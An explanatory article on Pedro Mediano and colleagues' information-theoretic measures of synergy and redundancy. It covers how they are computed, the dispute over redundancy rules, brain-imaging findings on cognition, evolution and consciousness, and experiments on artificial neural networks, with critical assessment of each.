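# Pedro Mediano's research on synergy in brains and artificial neural networks

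## What synergy means and how Mediano and his colleagues measure it

Pedro Mediano is a computer scientist who studies how the parts of a complex system, such as brain regions or the units of an artificial neural network, hold and combine information. After a physics degree in Valencia, he did a doctorate at Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan (2014–2019) and then, according to his CV, held a research post in psychology at Cambridge. Imperial's profile, *Dr Pedro Mediano*, now lists him as Associate Professor in Neural Computation. He is joint first author, with Fernando Rosas, of Integrated Information Decomposition (ΦID), a mathematical method that separates the information several parts of a system duplicate from the information they hold only together.

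The neuroscientist Andrea Luppi led the best-known application to the brain, *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, by Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022). Mediano co-conceived that study and contributed to its data analysis. He is also last author, usually the senior researcher's position, of two studies of artificial networks. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on several tasks. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) studied large language models, the systems behind chatbots. All three studies link synergy to the more demanding kinds of processing. How meaningful this similarity between brains and machines is depends on the researchers' choices about what to count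 as synergy.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Mediano and his colleagues build their measures of synergy from mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. If a lamp lights up for heads and stays dark for tails, it shares one bit with the coin. If the lamp flickers at random instead, the mutual information is zero.

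When there are two sources of information, a single total does not distinguish between redundant, unique and synergistic information. Luppi and colleagues explain the difference with a pair of eyes. When one eye is closed, most of the scene remains visible, including its colours, because each eye supplies that information on its own. This information is redundant. A strip at the edge of the visual field disappears because only the closed eye supplied it, which makes it that eye's unique information. Stereoscopic depth is also lost. It is synergistic information because it comes from comparing the two views, and neither eye can supply it alone.

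Paul Williams and Randall Beer turned the distinction into algebra in 2010 under the name Partial Information Decomposition (PID). For two sources X and Y and a target Z, they split the information that the pair carries about the target into four parts:

I(X,Y;Z) = Red + Un(X) + Un(Y) + Syn

Each source by itself carries the redundant part plus its own unique part:

I(X;Z) = Red + Un(X)

I(Y;Z) = Red + Un(Y)

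Shannon's formulas give the three quantities on the left, but the right-hand sides contain four unknowns, so the three equations have no unique solution. Researchers have to add a rule that fixes one of the unknowns, usually redundancy, and can then find the other three by subtraction.

The rule that Mediano and his collaborators mostly use is minimum mutual information (MMI), which comes from Adam Barrett, a co-author of ΦID. It sets redundancy equal to the information carried by the less informative source:

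Red = min{I(X;Z), I(Y;Z)}

Synergy then equals what both sources supply together, minus what the better source supplies alone.

Let X and Y be independent fair coins that show 0 or 1, and let Z be their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Either coin alone gives no information about Z, but the two together determine it, so the one bit of information they provide about Z is all synergy. If X, Y and Z are instead three copies of one coin, X and Y each provide the full bit about Z, so that bit is redundant.

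The AND rule mixes the two. Z is 1 only when both independent coins show 1, which happens a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about Z is 0.811 bits. Knowing both coins removes all of it. If only one coin is known, Z must be 0 when that coin shows 0 and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when it shows 1. On average, half a bit of uncertainty remains, so knowing either coin alone gives 0.311 bits of information about Z.

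| Case | X alone | Y alone | Both together | Redundancy | Unique | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Identical copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two rows also show a trade-off that runs through all of this research. A bit stored in two identical copies survives the loss of one copy, whereas losing one input of XOR leaves no information about the output. Redundancy makes a system robust but requires storing the same thing twice. Synergy is fragile but economical, because a group of units has far more combinations than members. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) makes this point about circuits, software agents and human teams. A brain needs both redundancy and synergy, because it has to protect signals and also combine them to compute.

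In *What it is like to be a bit*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2021) stress that synergy and redundancy describe how information is carried, whatever its content. For example, two eyes can redundantly carry the redness of an apple or the colour of a predator. A high synergy score therefore doesn't show what a brain region or a network unit represents.

### Adding time

A recording of brain activity has no obvious target Z, so ΦID takes the system's own future as the target and measures what the present state of the parts reveals about it. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues introduced the idea in a 2019 preprint, *Beyond integrated information*, and followed it with a reworked preprint, *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021). They published the latest version, *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information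 Decomposition*, in the journal *PNAS* on 22 September 2025. Luppi's group had already used the method in the 2022 study and in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2024).

Take two units and write down the state of both at one moment and at the next. The mutual information between the earlier pair of states and the later pair is the time-delayed mutual information, the total that flows from past to future:

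TDMI = I(past of 1, past of 2; future of 1, future of 2)

Ordinary PID treats the future as a single variable, so it can sort this total by where the information comes from but not by where it goes. ΦID sorts it by both. Two units may hold information redundantly, uniquely in unit 1, uniquely in unit 2, or synergistically, and one step later they may hold it in any of the same four ways, which gives 16 parts. Information unique to unit 1 that becomes unique to unit 2 has been transferred, and if it becomes redundant instead, it has been copied. Mediano and colleagues call it downward causation when information begins as synergy and ends in a single unit, because a property of the pair has shaped one member.

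The algebra has the same gap as before, now with 15 equations for 16 unknowns. An extension of MMI closes it. The redundancy between past and future is the smallest amount of information that the past of either unit carries about the future of either unit:

min over i and j of I(past of unit i; future of unit j)

The studies of brains and language models rely almost entirely on two of the 16 parts. Persistent redundancy is information that both units duplicate in the past and still duplicate in the future. Persistent synergy is information that they hold jointly in the past and still hold jointly in the future.

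If two units show the same random bit and keep showing it, each unit's past perfectly predicts both units' futures, so all four comparisons in the formula give one bit. The total flow is also one bit, and all of it is persistent redundancy.

Mediano and colleagues describe a system at the opposite extreme. Its two units change at random at every step, except that they match if they matched before and differ if they differed before. From the state (0,1), for example, the pair moves to (0,1) or (1,0) with equal chance. Each unit on its own looks like a series of coin tosses, so active information storage, which measures how well a unit's past predicts its own future, is zero. Transfer entropy, a standard measure of information flow from one unit to another, is also zero. But the pair preserves one bit of information indefinitely, namely whether the units match, and that bit is pure persistent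 synergy.

This parity example is also the best argument for having 16 parts at all. An older measure of integrated information subtracts what each part carries forward by itself from what the whole carries forward. It assigns one bit to the parity system, one bit to a system in which a unit simply takes over the other's last state, and one bit to a system in which the XOR of both units sets the next state of one. ΦID locates the bit in a different part each time: persistent synergy, transfer and downward causation. (The same analysis produced a corrected version of the older measure, revised Φ.)

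ΦID has limits even when it is calculated correctly. It compares only two moments, so it can miss the influence of older states unless the latest state contains everything that matters for the next one. When the data come from passive recording, the results concern prediction. They describe what a system does but don't identify the underlying mechanism.

### From pairs of units to a ranking

Luppi and colleagues divided the brain into 232 regions and computed persistent synergy and persistent redundancy for each of the 26,796 pairs. To get from pairs to single regions, they added up each region's synergy with all the others and did the same for redundancy. They then ranked the regions by each total, with the highest value receiving the highest rank, and subtracted each region's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. The result is the synergy-redundancy rank, and regions with high values make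 up the synergistic core.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues follow the same steps for the components of language models, except that they average over pairs instead of summing. This leaves the order unchanged because every unit has the same number of partners. Proca and colleagues' method for small networks differs more. They used PID without the extension in time, took the next layer of the network as the target, and ranked neurons by their average synergy alone. A "synergistic neuron" in their study could therefore also have high redundancy, so the label does not have quite the same meaning as it does for a brain region.

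The ranks are relative, so a unit can have a positive score and still hold more redundancy than synergy. Suppose three units have synergy totals of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 bits and redundancy totals of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 bits. The third unit ranks highest for synergy and lowest for redundancy, so its score is 3 − 1 = +2, the highest in the system. It still holds about thirteen times as much redundancy as synergy. Luppi and colleagues likewise warn that a positive value on their brain map means only that a region leans towards synergy compared with the rest of the brain.

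Both rankings use the same numbers, from one up to the number of units, so the differences between them always sum to zero. Unless the two orders are identical, some units must have a positive difference, even in a system of pure noise. The evidence therefore has to come from where these units are, whether they appear in the same place in different systems, and what happens when someone damages them, rather than from their mere existence.

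The values for pairs also define two networks over the same units, one with synergy as the strength of each link and one with redundancy. Two standard measures describe their shape:

- Global efficiency is the average, over all pairs of nodes, of one divided by the length of the shortest path between them, and it is high when information can get from anywhere to anywhere easily.
- Modularity is the degree to which a network falls into groups with dense links inside them and sparse links between them.

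### The dispute over redundancy

Everything above depends on a rule for redundancy, and specialists have not agreed on one. They have proposed many, with motivations from neuroscience, cryptography and game theory. More work is unlikely to settle the disagreement, because some of the properties people want from such a rule are incompatible with one another. Mediano and colleagues acknowledge this, as do Riedl and Rosas. Rosas, one of the method's developers, is an author of both papers.

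MMI can mislead because it compares amounts of information without checking whether the information is the same. Let X and Y be independent coins again, and let Z be a written record of both. Intuitively, each coin supplies one unique bit. But each coin alone gives one bit about Z and the pair gives two, so MMI returns one bit of redundancy, no unique information and one bit of synergy. This redundancy and synergy are spurious, since the coins are independent and Z records them without combining them. By construction, MMI never assigns unique information to the less informative source, so it cannot reproduce the two-eyes example, where each eye has a strip of its own.

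Riedl and Rosas therefore treat MMI as an upper bound on redundancy when the data do not follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). In the PID equations, if the measured quantities are fixed, overestimating redundancy by one bit lowers the unique information from each source by one bit and raises synergy by one bit.

Defenders of the method reply that the choice of rule matters much less for Gaussian variables, because many of the competing rules then reduce to MMI. Luppi and colleagues argue that Gaussian models describe functional MRI signals adequately, and they obtained similar results after reducing the signals to two values, high and low. Mediano and colleagues repeated their data analyses with a different rule, common change in surprisal. Across 1,053 datasets from biology, physics, society and simulation, the values of revised Φ under the two rules correlated at 0.95. They compare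 choosing a rule to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, where no option suits every problem and a careful analyst checks whether the conclusion holds under a different one.

That is a fair defence of the brain results, but it does not solve the coin problem. If two independent Gaussian signals replace the coins, and the target records both with a little noise, MMI still gives nonzero redundancy between them. The target in ΦID is the joint future of two units, so such a case is not unusual.

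The Gaussian argument is weaker for artificial networks, since their units often respond in sharply non-linear ways. Proca and colleagues note that different rules can strongly disagree, but the results of their logic-gate and simulated-world experiments held when they checked them with I_min, Williams and Beer's original rule. I_min takes the minimum separately for each value of the target and then averages. But it gives the same answer as MMI for the record of two coins, so agreement between the two rules cannot rule out that error. The methods section of the language-model study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gives I_min, while Riedl and Rosas describe the same analysis as using MMI, so it is unclear which rule the study used.

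A separate weakness is that measuring only pairs misses synergy found in larger groups but not in pairs. If Z records whether three coins show an odd or even number of heads, any two coins reveal nothing about Z. Every pair therefore scores zero for synergy, although all three coins together determine Z completely. The restriction to pairs keeps the calculation feasible, because the number of parts in a full decomposition grows faster than exponentially with the number of sources. Riedl and Rosas put the practical limit below six variables. Proca and colleagues compared pairs with whole layers in networks with ten neurons per layer and found that the two scales behaved similarly.

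## Evidence from brain scans: cognition, primate evolution and loss of consciousness

### The resting brain

For the 2022 study, Luppi and colleagues used functional MRI scans of 100 young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain data. Functional MRI tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The participants lay in the scanner for about 15 minutes with no task to do, while the scanner took a new image every 0.72 seconds.

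In the synergy-redundancy ranking of the 232 regions, redundancy was prominent in the regions for touch and movement, in most visual regions and in the salience network, which responds to events that demand attention. Synergy was prominent in the default mode network and the executive control network. The default mode network, which includes the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex, is active when people remember, imagine the future or think about themselves. The executive control network lies in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex and supports demanding tasks.

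The team compared the map with NeuroSynth, which pools the results of thousands of published brain-imaging studies. Regions with relatively more redundancy matched the topics of hearing, vision and motion, while those with relatively more synergy matched social cognition, memory and cognitive control. These matches only show where in the brain synergy and redundancy are relatively high. They don't show that synergy rises when people think hard, since nobody in the sample performed a task, or that people with more synergy think better. Comparing patients with healthy people comes closer to testing whether people with more synergy think better, and *Synergistic and redundant information dynamics are modulated by Alzheimer’s disease* does this by applying ΦID to brain scans.

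The map captures synergy, which older methods miss. Neuroscientists usually measure functional connectivity, the correlation between the signals of two regions, and often read a high value as a sign that the regions integrate information. In the 2022 data, the pattern of functional connectivity correlated at 0.62 with the pattern of redundancy and at −0.29 with the pattern of synergy. *Time-varying synergy/redundancy dominance in the human cerebral cortex* cites several studies with a similar result, in which functional connectivity captured redundancy almost exclusively. High functional connectivity may therefore mean only that two regions hold the same information.

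The synergy and redundancy networks also had very different shapes:

| Measure | Synergy network | Redundancy network |
|---|---|---|
| Global efficiency | 2.47 | 0.07 |
| Modularity | 0.003 | 0.29 |
| Average link within a functional network | 2.41 | 0.087 |
| Average link between functional networks | 2.47 | 0.026 |

The last two rows explain most of the contrast in the first two, which could otherwise be mistaken for a finding about layout. Synergy links are all about equally strong, so the direct link between two regions is nearly always the shortest path, and global efficiency is close to the average link strength. Regions joined by equally strong links also cannot be divided into separate groups, which keeps modularity near zero. The difference in efficiency therefore mainly reflects how much larger the synergy values are, about 70 times on average.

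Redundant links between brain regions are over three times as strong within functional networks as between them, whereas synergistic links are slightly stronger between networks. Luppi and colleagues found the same pattern after dividing each link's strength by the pair's total information flow.

Redundancy averaged 0.074 between regions with a direct white-matter tract and 0.029 between regions without one. Synergy was very slightly lower with a direct tract (2.43) than without (2.46). The researchers think direct wiring keeps sensory and motor channels reliable, while indirect routes give separate streams of information more chance to mix.

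In *The "Synergistic Core" of the Human Brain?*, a blog post about the preprint, Neuroskeptic pointed out a simpler way for synergy to appear. Two regions could look synergistic without exchanging any signals if both received input from other regions that were interacting. Analyzing regions in pairs cannot rule this out.

### Macaques, chimpanzees and human genes

If synergy supports the abilities in which humans excel, human brains might rely on it more than those of other primates. Luppi and colleagues tested this by comparing humans with 10 awake macaques, which were scanned at rest over 19 sessions. For each pair of brain regions, they divided synergy and redundancy by the total information flow, then averaged these shares over the brain. Synergy's share was 93.7% in humans and 90.1% in macaques, while redundancy's was 1.2% and 1.1%. The other parts of the decomposition, such as transfer,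 made up the remaining 5% and 9%.

The gap in synergy is large compared with the spread within each species (standard deviation below 0.01). But the statistical test treated the 19 sessions as separate data points, although nine of the animals contributed two each, so it overstates the amount of independent evidence.

A more serious worry is that the macaque scanner took an image every 2.6 seconds, compared with every 0.72 seconds for the humans. Blood signals change slowly, so the present state predicts the next one better over a shorter interval. This could alter the shares even if the species did not differ.

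To check, the team simulated human scans at the macaque interval of 2.6 seconds. Their model gave each brain region excitatory and inhibitory populations of neurons, linked the regions according to human white-matter anatomy, and converted the activity into blood signals. They adjusted its one free parameter, the overall strength of coupling between regions, until the simulation resembled the real human scans, which were taken every 0.72 seconds. Then they generated 100 new simulations at 2.6 seconds.

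Synergy's share was still higher in the simulated humans than in the real macaques (p < 0.001), so the scan interval alone probably doesn't explain the gap. However, redundancy's share was also higher in the simulated humans (p = 0.036), although the real scans had shown no difference. The simulation thus supports the claim that human brains have more synergy, but not the claim that only synergy differs. Comparing a model's output with real recordings also introduces other differences.

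Later work from Mediano's group casts doubt on the division by total information flow. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* that synergy does not grow in proportion to the total. They generated thousands of random Gaussian systems with two sources and one target at fixed totals. Unique information dominated most systems when the total was about 1.4 bits, while synergy dominated most systems at about 4.3 bits.

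In the extreme case where two continuous sources determine the target without noise, they provide infinite information together but only a finite amount each, so the rest must be synergy. A brain with a larger total flow could therefore have a larger share of synergy even if its regions interacted in the same way.

Liardi and colleagues propose comparing each system with random systems that have the same total information flow and reporting where it falls among them. The 2022 study partly controlled for this total by keeping only the 28 people whose average functional connectivity fell within the macaque range, and the difference between species remained. But matching the species on functional connectivity does not match them on total information flow.

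The macaque map broadly resembled the human one, with high redundancy in sensory and motor regions, but the prefrontal cortex leaned towards redundancy in macaques and strongly towards synergy in humans. The location of this difference is suggestive because the prefrontal cortex expanded a great deal during human evolution.

Luppi and colleagues then compared the synergy-redundancy rank of cortical regions with a published map of how much each region grew between chimpanzees and humans. Across 57 regions of the left hemisphere, expansion correlated with the rank at ρ = 0.40, where ρ is a correlation between rank orders that runs from −1 to 1. The rank also correlated, at ρ = 0.48, with the activity of the 405 human-accelerated genes expressed mainly in the brain. Human-accelerated genes are associated with stretches of the genome that changed unusually fast in the human lineage.

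Neighbouring brain regions tend to resemble each other, which makes any two smooth maps likely to correlate. The team therefore compared both results with 10,000 randomly rotated maps, and both remained significant (p = 0.010 and p = 0.002). However, regions that process the senses differ in many ways from regions that combine information, so a match between two maps that both follow this division doesn't show that evolution favoured synergy in particular.

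### Synapses, receptors and the surrogate maps

The researchers also looked for a biological basis for synergy. One candidate was the density of synapses, the contacts through which neurons communicate, which they measured with radioactive tracers in 15 healthy older volunteers. They reduced the measurements to two spatial patterns, which correlated only weakly with the synergy-redundancy rank (0.22 and 0.28). Neither correlation passed the usual 0.05 threshold in the rotation test (p = 0.053 and p = 0.059). The rank correlated more strongly with glycolytic index, a measure of glucose use beyond what oxygen consumption predicts, and with the diversity of receptors for chemical signals.

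As a further check, the team built three kinds of surrogate map. For the first, they shuffled the synergy values between regions and kept the real redundancy ranks. For the second, they replaced the synergy ranks with random ones that had the same negative correlation with redundancy. For the third, they scrambled each region's signal so that regions no longer correlated with one another, then recalculated everything.

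| Brain feature | Real map | Shuffled synergy | Random synergy ranks | Scrambled signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion since chimpanzees | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.09 |
| Human-accelerated brain genes | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Synaptic density, first pattern | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Synaptic density, second pattern | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Glycolytic index | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
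| Receptor diversity | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.54 | −0.16 |

Luppi and colleagues write that surrogate data cannot reproduce their associations, which is a fair description of the results for expansion and genes but not of the whole table. Random synergy ranks matched the receptor result exactly, and shuffled synergy had a higher correlation with the second synaptic pattern than the real map did.

This is possible because the first two surrogates keep the real redundancy ranks, which make up half of the score. A feature that is rare in redundant regions will correlate with the score whatever the synergy values are. The evolutionary findings are therefore better evidence about synergy than the findings on synapses and receptors.

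### A workspace with gateways and broadcasters

The 2024 study connected the synergistic core with two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a central workspace integrates it and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. According to integrated information theory, a system's degree of consciousness depends on how much information the whole generates beyond what its parts generate separately. The workspace theory treats integration as one necessary step toward consciousness, whereas integrated information theory equates the two.

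Luppi and colleagues combined the two to propose a synergistic workspace with three stages. Gateway regions gather information from specialised parts of the brain, the workspace integrates it, and broadcaster regions send out copies of the result. Gathering from many sources should appear as synergy with many parts of the brain, and sending out copies should appear as redundancy with many parts.

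To find these regions, the team used the participation coefficient, which measures how widely a region's links spread over the brain's functional networks:

P = 1 − Σ (strength of links to network s ÷ total strength of links)²

The sum runs over eight networks. The coefficient is 1 − 1 = 0 for a region whose links all stay in one network, and 1 − 8 × (1/8)² = 0.875 for a region whose links spread equally over all eight. The researchers ranked the workspace regions by this coefficient once for synergy and once for redundancy. They classified regions that ranked higher for synergy than for redundancy as gateways, and those that ranked higher for redundancy as broadcasters.

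Gateways lay mainly in the default mode network and broadcasters mainly in the executive control network, especially the lateral prefrontal cortex. Workspace theorists had already identified the lateral prefrontal cortex as a major broadcaster on other grounds, so this result supports the proposal.

The measurements do not fully justify these names, however. Gathering and broadcasting have a direction, but the synergy and redundancy values for a pair of regions do not show which one sends and which receives. Like the synergy-redundancy rank, the procedure would also find both groups in almost any set of regions.

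### Anaesthesia and brain injury

Luppi and colleagues tested whether the workspace matters for consciousness by analysing brain scans of volunteers taken before, during and after propofol anaesthesia. They excluded three of the 19 volunteers, leaving 16, although the paper gives the number as 15 in one place. They also analysed scans of 22 patients with long-term disorders of consciousness after severe brain injury. A change that appears under the drug, disappears on waking and also appears in the patients is less likely to be a side effect of propofol or of the injury.

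The team calculated integrated information for every pair among 454 regions, using both the older measure, Φ, and revised Φ (Φ_R). For two units, Φ is:

Φ = total information flow − information unit 1 carries about its own future − information unit 2 carries about its own future

When two units duplicate the same information, this formula subtracts it twice. For two units that keep showing the same random bit, Φ = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. It is hard to say what negative integration would mean. Revised Φ adds the persistent redundancy back:

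Φ_R = Φ + persistent redundancy

For the two copies, this gives −1 + 1 = 0.

Φ_R between several regions fell under propofol, recovered on waking and was also lower in the brain-injured patients. All of these shared reductions involved gateways in the default mode network, including the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex. The only changes in the older Φ common to anaesthesia and brain injury were increases.

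The two results are compatible because the older measure, Φ, equals Φ_R minus redundancy, so it rises whenever redundancy falls by more than Φ_R does. For example, if Φ_R falls from 1.0 to 0.8 bits when someone loses consciousness, and redundancy falls from 0.5 to 0.2 bits, then Φ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 bits.

Luppi and colleagues count the fall in Φ_R as support for the revised measure. But if researchers prefer Φ_R because it falls when consciousness fades, they need new data to confirm that integrated information falls when consciousness fades. The correction does have an independent motive, since it removes the negative values. A drop in Φ_R also doesn't necessarily mean a drop in persistent synergy, because Φ_R combines several kinds of synergy with information transferred between units, as Luppi and colleagues explained in 2021.

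Both groups may have included people who were conscious. Some of the patients were in a minimally conscious state, in which behaviour shows limited signs of awareness. The volunteers had stopped responding to speech, but people report dreams after anaesthesia in up to 27% of cases, and the authors accept that some participants may have been conscious but cut off from their surroundings.

Some connections showed the opposite change, with Φ_R increasing in parts of the frontal cortex, including the lateral prefrontal cortex. This is puzzling if broadcasting from there supports consciousness. However, no region showed these increases consistently when the team changed the statistical threshold or how it divided the brain, whereas the reductions in the medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus persisted.

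The authors name further limits. Blood oxygen is a slow and indirect sign of neural activity. Scanning people at rest may exaggerate the role of the default mode network, which is most active then, and understate that of the executive control network. Φ_R between pairs of regions also doesn't measure the integrated information of a whole brain, and it is based on a 2008 version of integrated information theory that the theory's supporters have since replaced twice.

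The main limitation is that the findings are correlational. Luppi and colleagues state that they do not claim Φ_R and synergy "represent a direct cause of consciousness, or are identical to it". They treat both as large-scale indicators that may point towards the underlying neural processes. In 2021, Luppi and colleagues also used Φ_R as their main measure of the level of consciousness without taking a position on whether integrated information and consciousness are the same thing. A loss of integration could help cause unconsciousness, result from it, or accompany it as another effect of the drug or injury.

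### Evidence from other methods

Luppi and colleagues cite Varley and colleagues' independent 2023 replication of the synergistic architecture. It used partial entropy decomposition, a relative of PID. As *Generalized decomposition of multivariate information* explains, this method splits up the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about the state of all the parts, without separating sources from a target. The similar result makes it less likely that the synergistic core is an artefact of ΦID or of the MMI rule. *Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex* goes beyond pairs, one of the extensions Neuroskeptic asked for.

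The other extension was to study people performing tasks. In *Higher-order and distributed synergistic functional interactions encode information gain in goal-directed learning*, Combrisson, Basanisi and colleagues (2025) used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields of neural activity and tracks much faster changes than functional MRI. They studied how the brain encodes information gain, the reduction in a learner's uncertainty about which actions cause which outcomes. Cortical regions encoded it synergistically in pairs, triplets and quadruplets. The larger groups spanned long distances and centred on the ventromedial and orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

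This is stronger evidence than the resting scans that synergy plays a role in cognition, because the synergy concerns something the participants were learning. It supports the general idea of long-range synergy but does not confirm the proposed division of labour. Combrisson and colleagues describe these frontal regions as key receivers of broadcast information, but did not test for gateways or broadcasters.

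Animal recordings complicate the contrast between redundant sensory processing and synergistic thought. For *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic*, researchers placed electrodes on the auditory and frontal cortex of five awake marmosets and played sequences containing unexpected sounds. Signals about the surprise were synergistic even at the lower stages of the auditory cortex, where one would expect redundancy based on the map of the resting human brain.

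The two results are compatible, since the human map ranks regions against one another and concerns the brain's own next state, while the marmoset study measured information about a sound. But they show that a sensory region's place on the resting map does not determine how it handles a particular task. In the researchers' simulations, synergy between the auditory and frontal regions also required strong long-distance connections in both directions, which fits poorly with the suggestion from the human scans that indirect routes favour synergy.

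## Training experiments on networks that learn several tasks

Brain scans had shown where synergy is high, but left open how and why a system becomes synergistic, and how redundant, unique and synergistic information map onto networks that learn in different ways. Proca and colleagues studied both questions in artificial networks, where researchers can choose what the network learns, record every neuron and then remove any of them.

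A network that learns two tasks can give each task its own neurons, which would appear as unique information. Or it can use the same neurons for both and distinguish the tasks by the neurons' joint activity, which would appear as synergy. Proca and colleagues expected synergy to matter most when a network has to draw on several sources of information.

Their networks had one or two layers of ten neurons each between input and output. After training, the team fixed the connections, ran the networks on test inputs and recorded the neurons' activity. Using MMI, they usually measured how much synergistic information pairs of neurons carried about the next layer, then averaged it over pairs and expressed it as a share of the mutual information. The main text gives significance levels for the changes in synergy but not how large the changes were. The methods section describes ten networks per setting,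 but most figure legends give a sample size of twenty.

### Logic gates, lesions and dropout

The simplest networks received two binary inputs. Some learned COPY, which repeats the first input and ignores the second, and others learned XOR, which requires both inputs.

The team silenced neurons one after another, starting with either the most or the least synergistic, without retraining the network. Accuracy fell more when they started with the most synergistic neurons, especially in the XOR networks. The result held with twenty neurons per layer.

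Proca and colleagues offer three explanations, which could all be true. The synergistic neurons may carry more information in total, they may carry the information needed to combine the inputs, or synergy may be easier to damage.

Part of the effect could also come from a difference between working and idle neurons. XOR needs only two hidden neurons, so most of the ten are spare, and the neurons used here output zero whenever their input is negative. A neuron that always outputs zero has no synergy with any other, and removing it changes nothing. A fairer test would compare neurons that carry equal amounts of information but differ in synergy.

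The team also trained networks with dropout, which silences a random selection of neurons at each training step. Dropout raised redundancy in the hidden layers for both gates (p < 0.001) and made the networks more robust. COPY networks trained this way kept their accuracy until more than half of their neurons were removed, but XOR networks still failed quickly when they lost their most synergistic neurons. The dropout result appears in the abstract of the 2022 preprint by Proca and colleagues. The 2024 version omits it there but keeps the experiment and the conclusion that redundancy provides robustness.

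Another dropout result exposes a problem with the measure. In COPY networks, dropout reduced both the redundancy and the synergy that the two inputs had about the first layer, while in XOR networks both remained. Proca and colleagues conclude that dropout makes a network discard irrelevant input. That is plausible, but the lost synergy need not have involved combining anything. The two inputs are independent, like the two coins whose written record misleads MMI, and the rule gives these values in bits:

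| What the first layer keeps | Redundancy | Unique | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs, side by side | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The first input only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the XOR of the inputs | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under MMI, a layer that only stores both inputs gets as many bits of synergy as a layer that computes their XOR, although synergy makes up 50% of its total rather than 100%. When a COPY network drops the second input, it moves from the first row to the second, and redundancy and synergy both fall to zero, as in the experiment. I_min has the same flaw. It matters for the multitask experiments too, because a network that has to keep more inputs can gain synergy under MMI without combining them.

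### Agents that learn by trial and error

In the second experiment, the networks controlled agents in Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional world for testing physical common sense. An agent stood on a platform with one pit in front of it and another behind. One pit held a reward and the other a penalty. The agent could not see into either pit, but it could detect the objects to its left and right. A wall represented 0 and a cardboard box represented 1, and the XOR of the two values determined which pit held the reward.

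After this task, the agents moved on to one of two series of harder tasks. In one, a third object appeared in front of the agent, and the correct pit depended on whether the number of boxes was odd or even. In the other, the rule stayed the same but the platform grew to 10, 20 and then 30 units, so the reward was further away. Training on each task stopped when the agent reached the maximum reward or after two million steps.

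Synergy rose between the end of the two-object task and the end of the three-object task (p < 0.01), although the agents never fully mastered the three-object task. It did not rise significantly with the longer platforms, which the agents did master. This shows that further training and a more distant reward do not raise synergy by themselves. The team tested each network on all the tasks in its series at every stage, so the rise reflects a change in the network and not in the test inputs.

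It is less clear what that change was. Measuring pairs of inputs cannot detect the three-way synergy that the rule requires, as with the three coins. An agent that began to register the third object more strongly would also gain pairwise synergy under MMI, even if it never learned to combine all three.

### Similar and dissimilar tasks

The third experiment compared pairs of similar tasks with pairs of dissimilar ones. It used recurrent networks, in which neurons also receive the layer's previous activity as input. The tasks came from NeuroGym, a collection based on neuroscience experiments, and the networks learned them from correct answers instead of rewards. In each of the four tasks, the network had to report which of two signals was stronger. The relevant signals came through one of two groups of input channels, called modalities by analogy with sight and hearing. In two of the tasks,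 the other modality carried distracting signals.

Each network learned two tasks, which were congruent if they relied on the same modality and incongruent if they relied on different ones. Some networks learned the tasks in sequence, with 40,000 training steps for each, and others learned both together over 80,000 steps. In sequential training, learning the second task can overwrite what the network learned for the first. In the synergy calculation, the sources were pairs drawn from the inputs and the hidden neurons at one time step, and the target was the hidden layer at the next.

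Networks that learned an incongruent pair of tasks together were more accurate and had more synergy than networks that learned the two tasks in sequence. For congruent pairs, the two training methods gave similar accuracy and synergy. Among the networks that learned both tasks together, those with incongruent pairs had more synergy than those with congruent pairs (p < 0.0001).

The comparison between congruent and incongruent task pairs is more informative than the comparison between training methods, because all of its networks had learned both tasks. When training methods were compared, forgetting lowered both accuracy and synergy, so that comparison cannot separate synergy from successful learning.

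Proca and colleagues interpret the higher synergy as a capacity to integrate modalities, but no trial required a network to combine the two. The network only had to use one and, in some tasks, ignore the other. It also received a cue indicating the current task, and combining that cue with the signals would be genuine synergy. But a network that handles both modalities must also carry signals from both in its hidden layer, and MMI can count this as synergy even if the signals stay separate.

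Expressing synergy as a share of total information doesn't remove the problem. Liardi and colleagues later found that this share tends to grow with total information, even in random systems. A network that uses two modalities may well carry more information than a network that uses one.

### Does synergy help networks learn?

These experiments are good evidence that the tasks a network learns affect its measured synergy. The published abstract goes further and suggests that networks use synergy "for flexible and efficient learning". To support this, researchers would have to raise synergy and see whether learning improves. The lesions don't fill the gap, because the team removed neurons only after training and only in the logic-gate networks, each of which had learned a single task. (Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues came closer in language models by training the synergistic core separately.)

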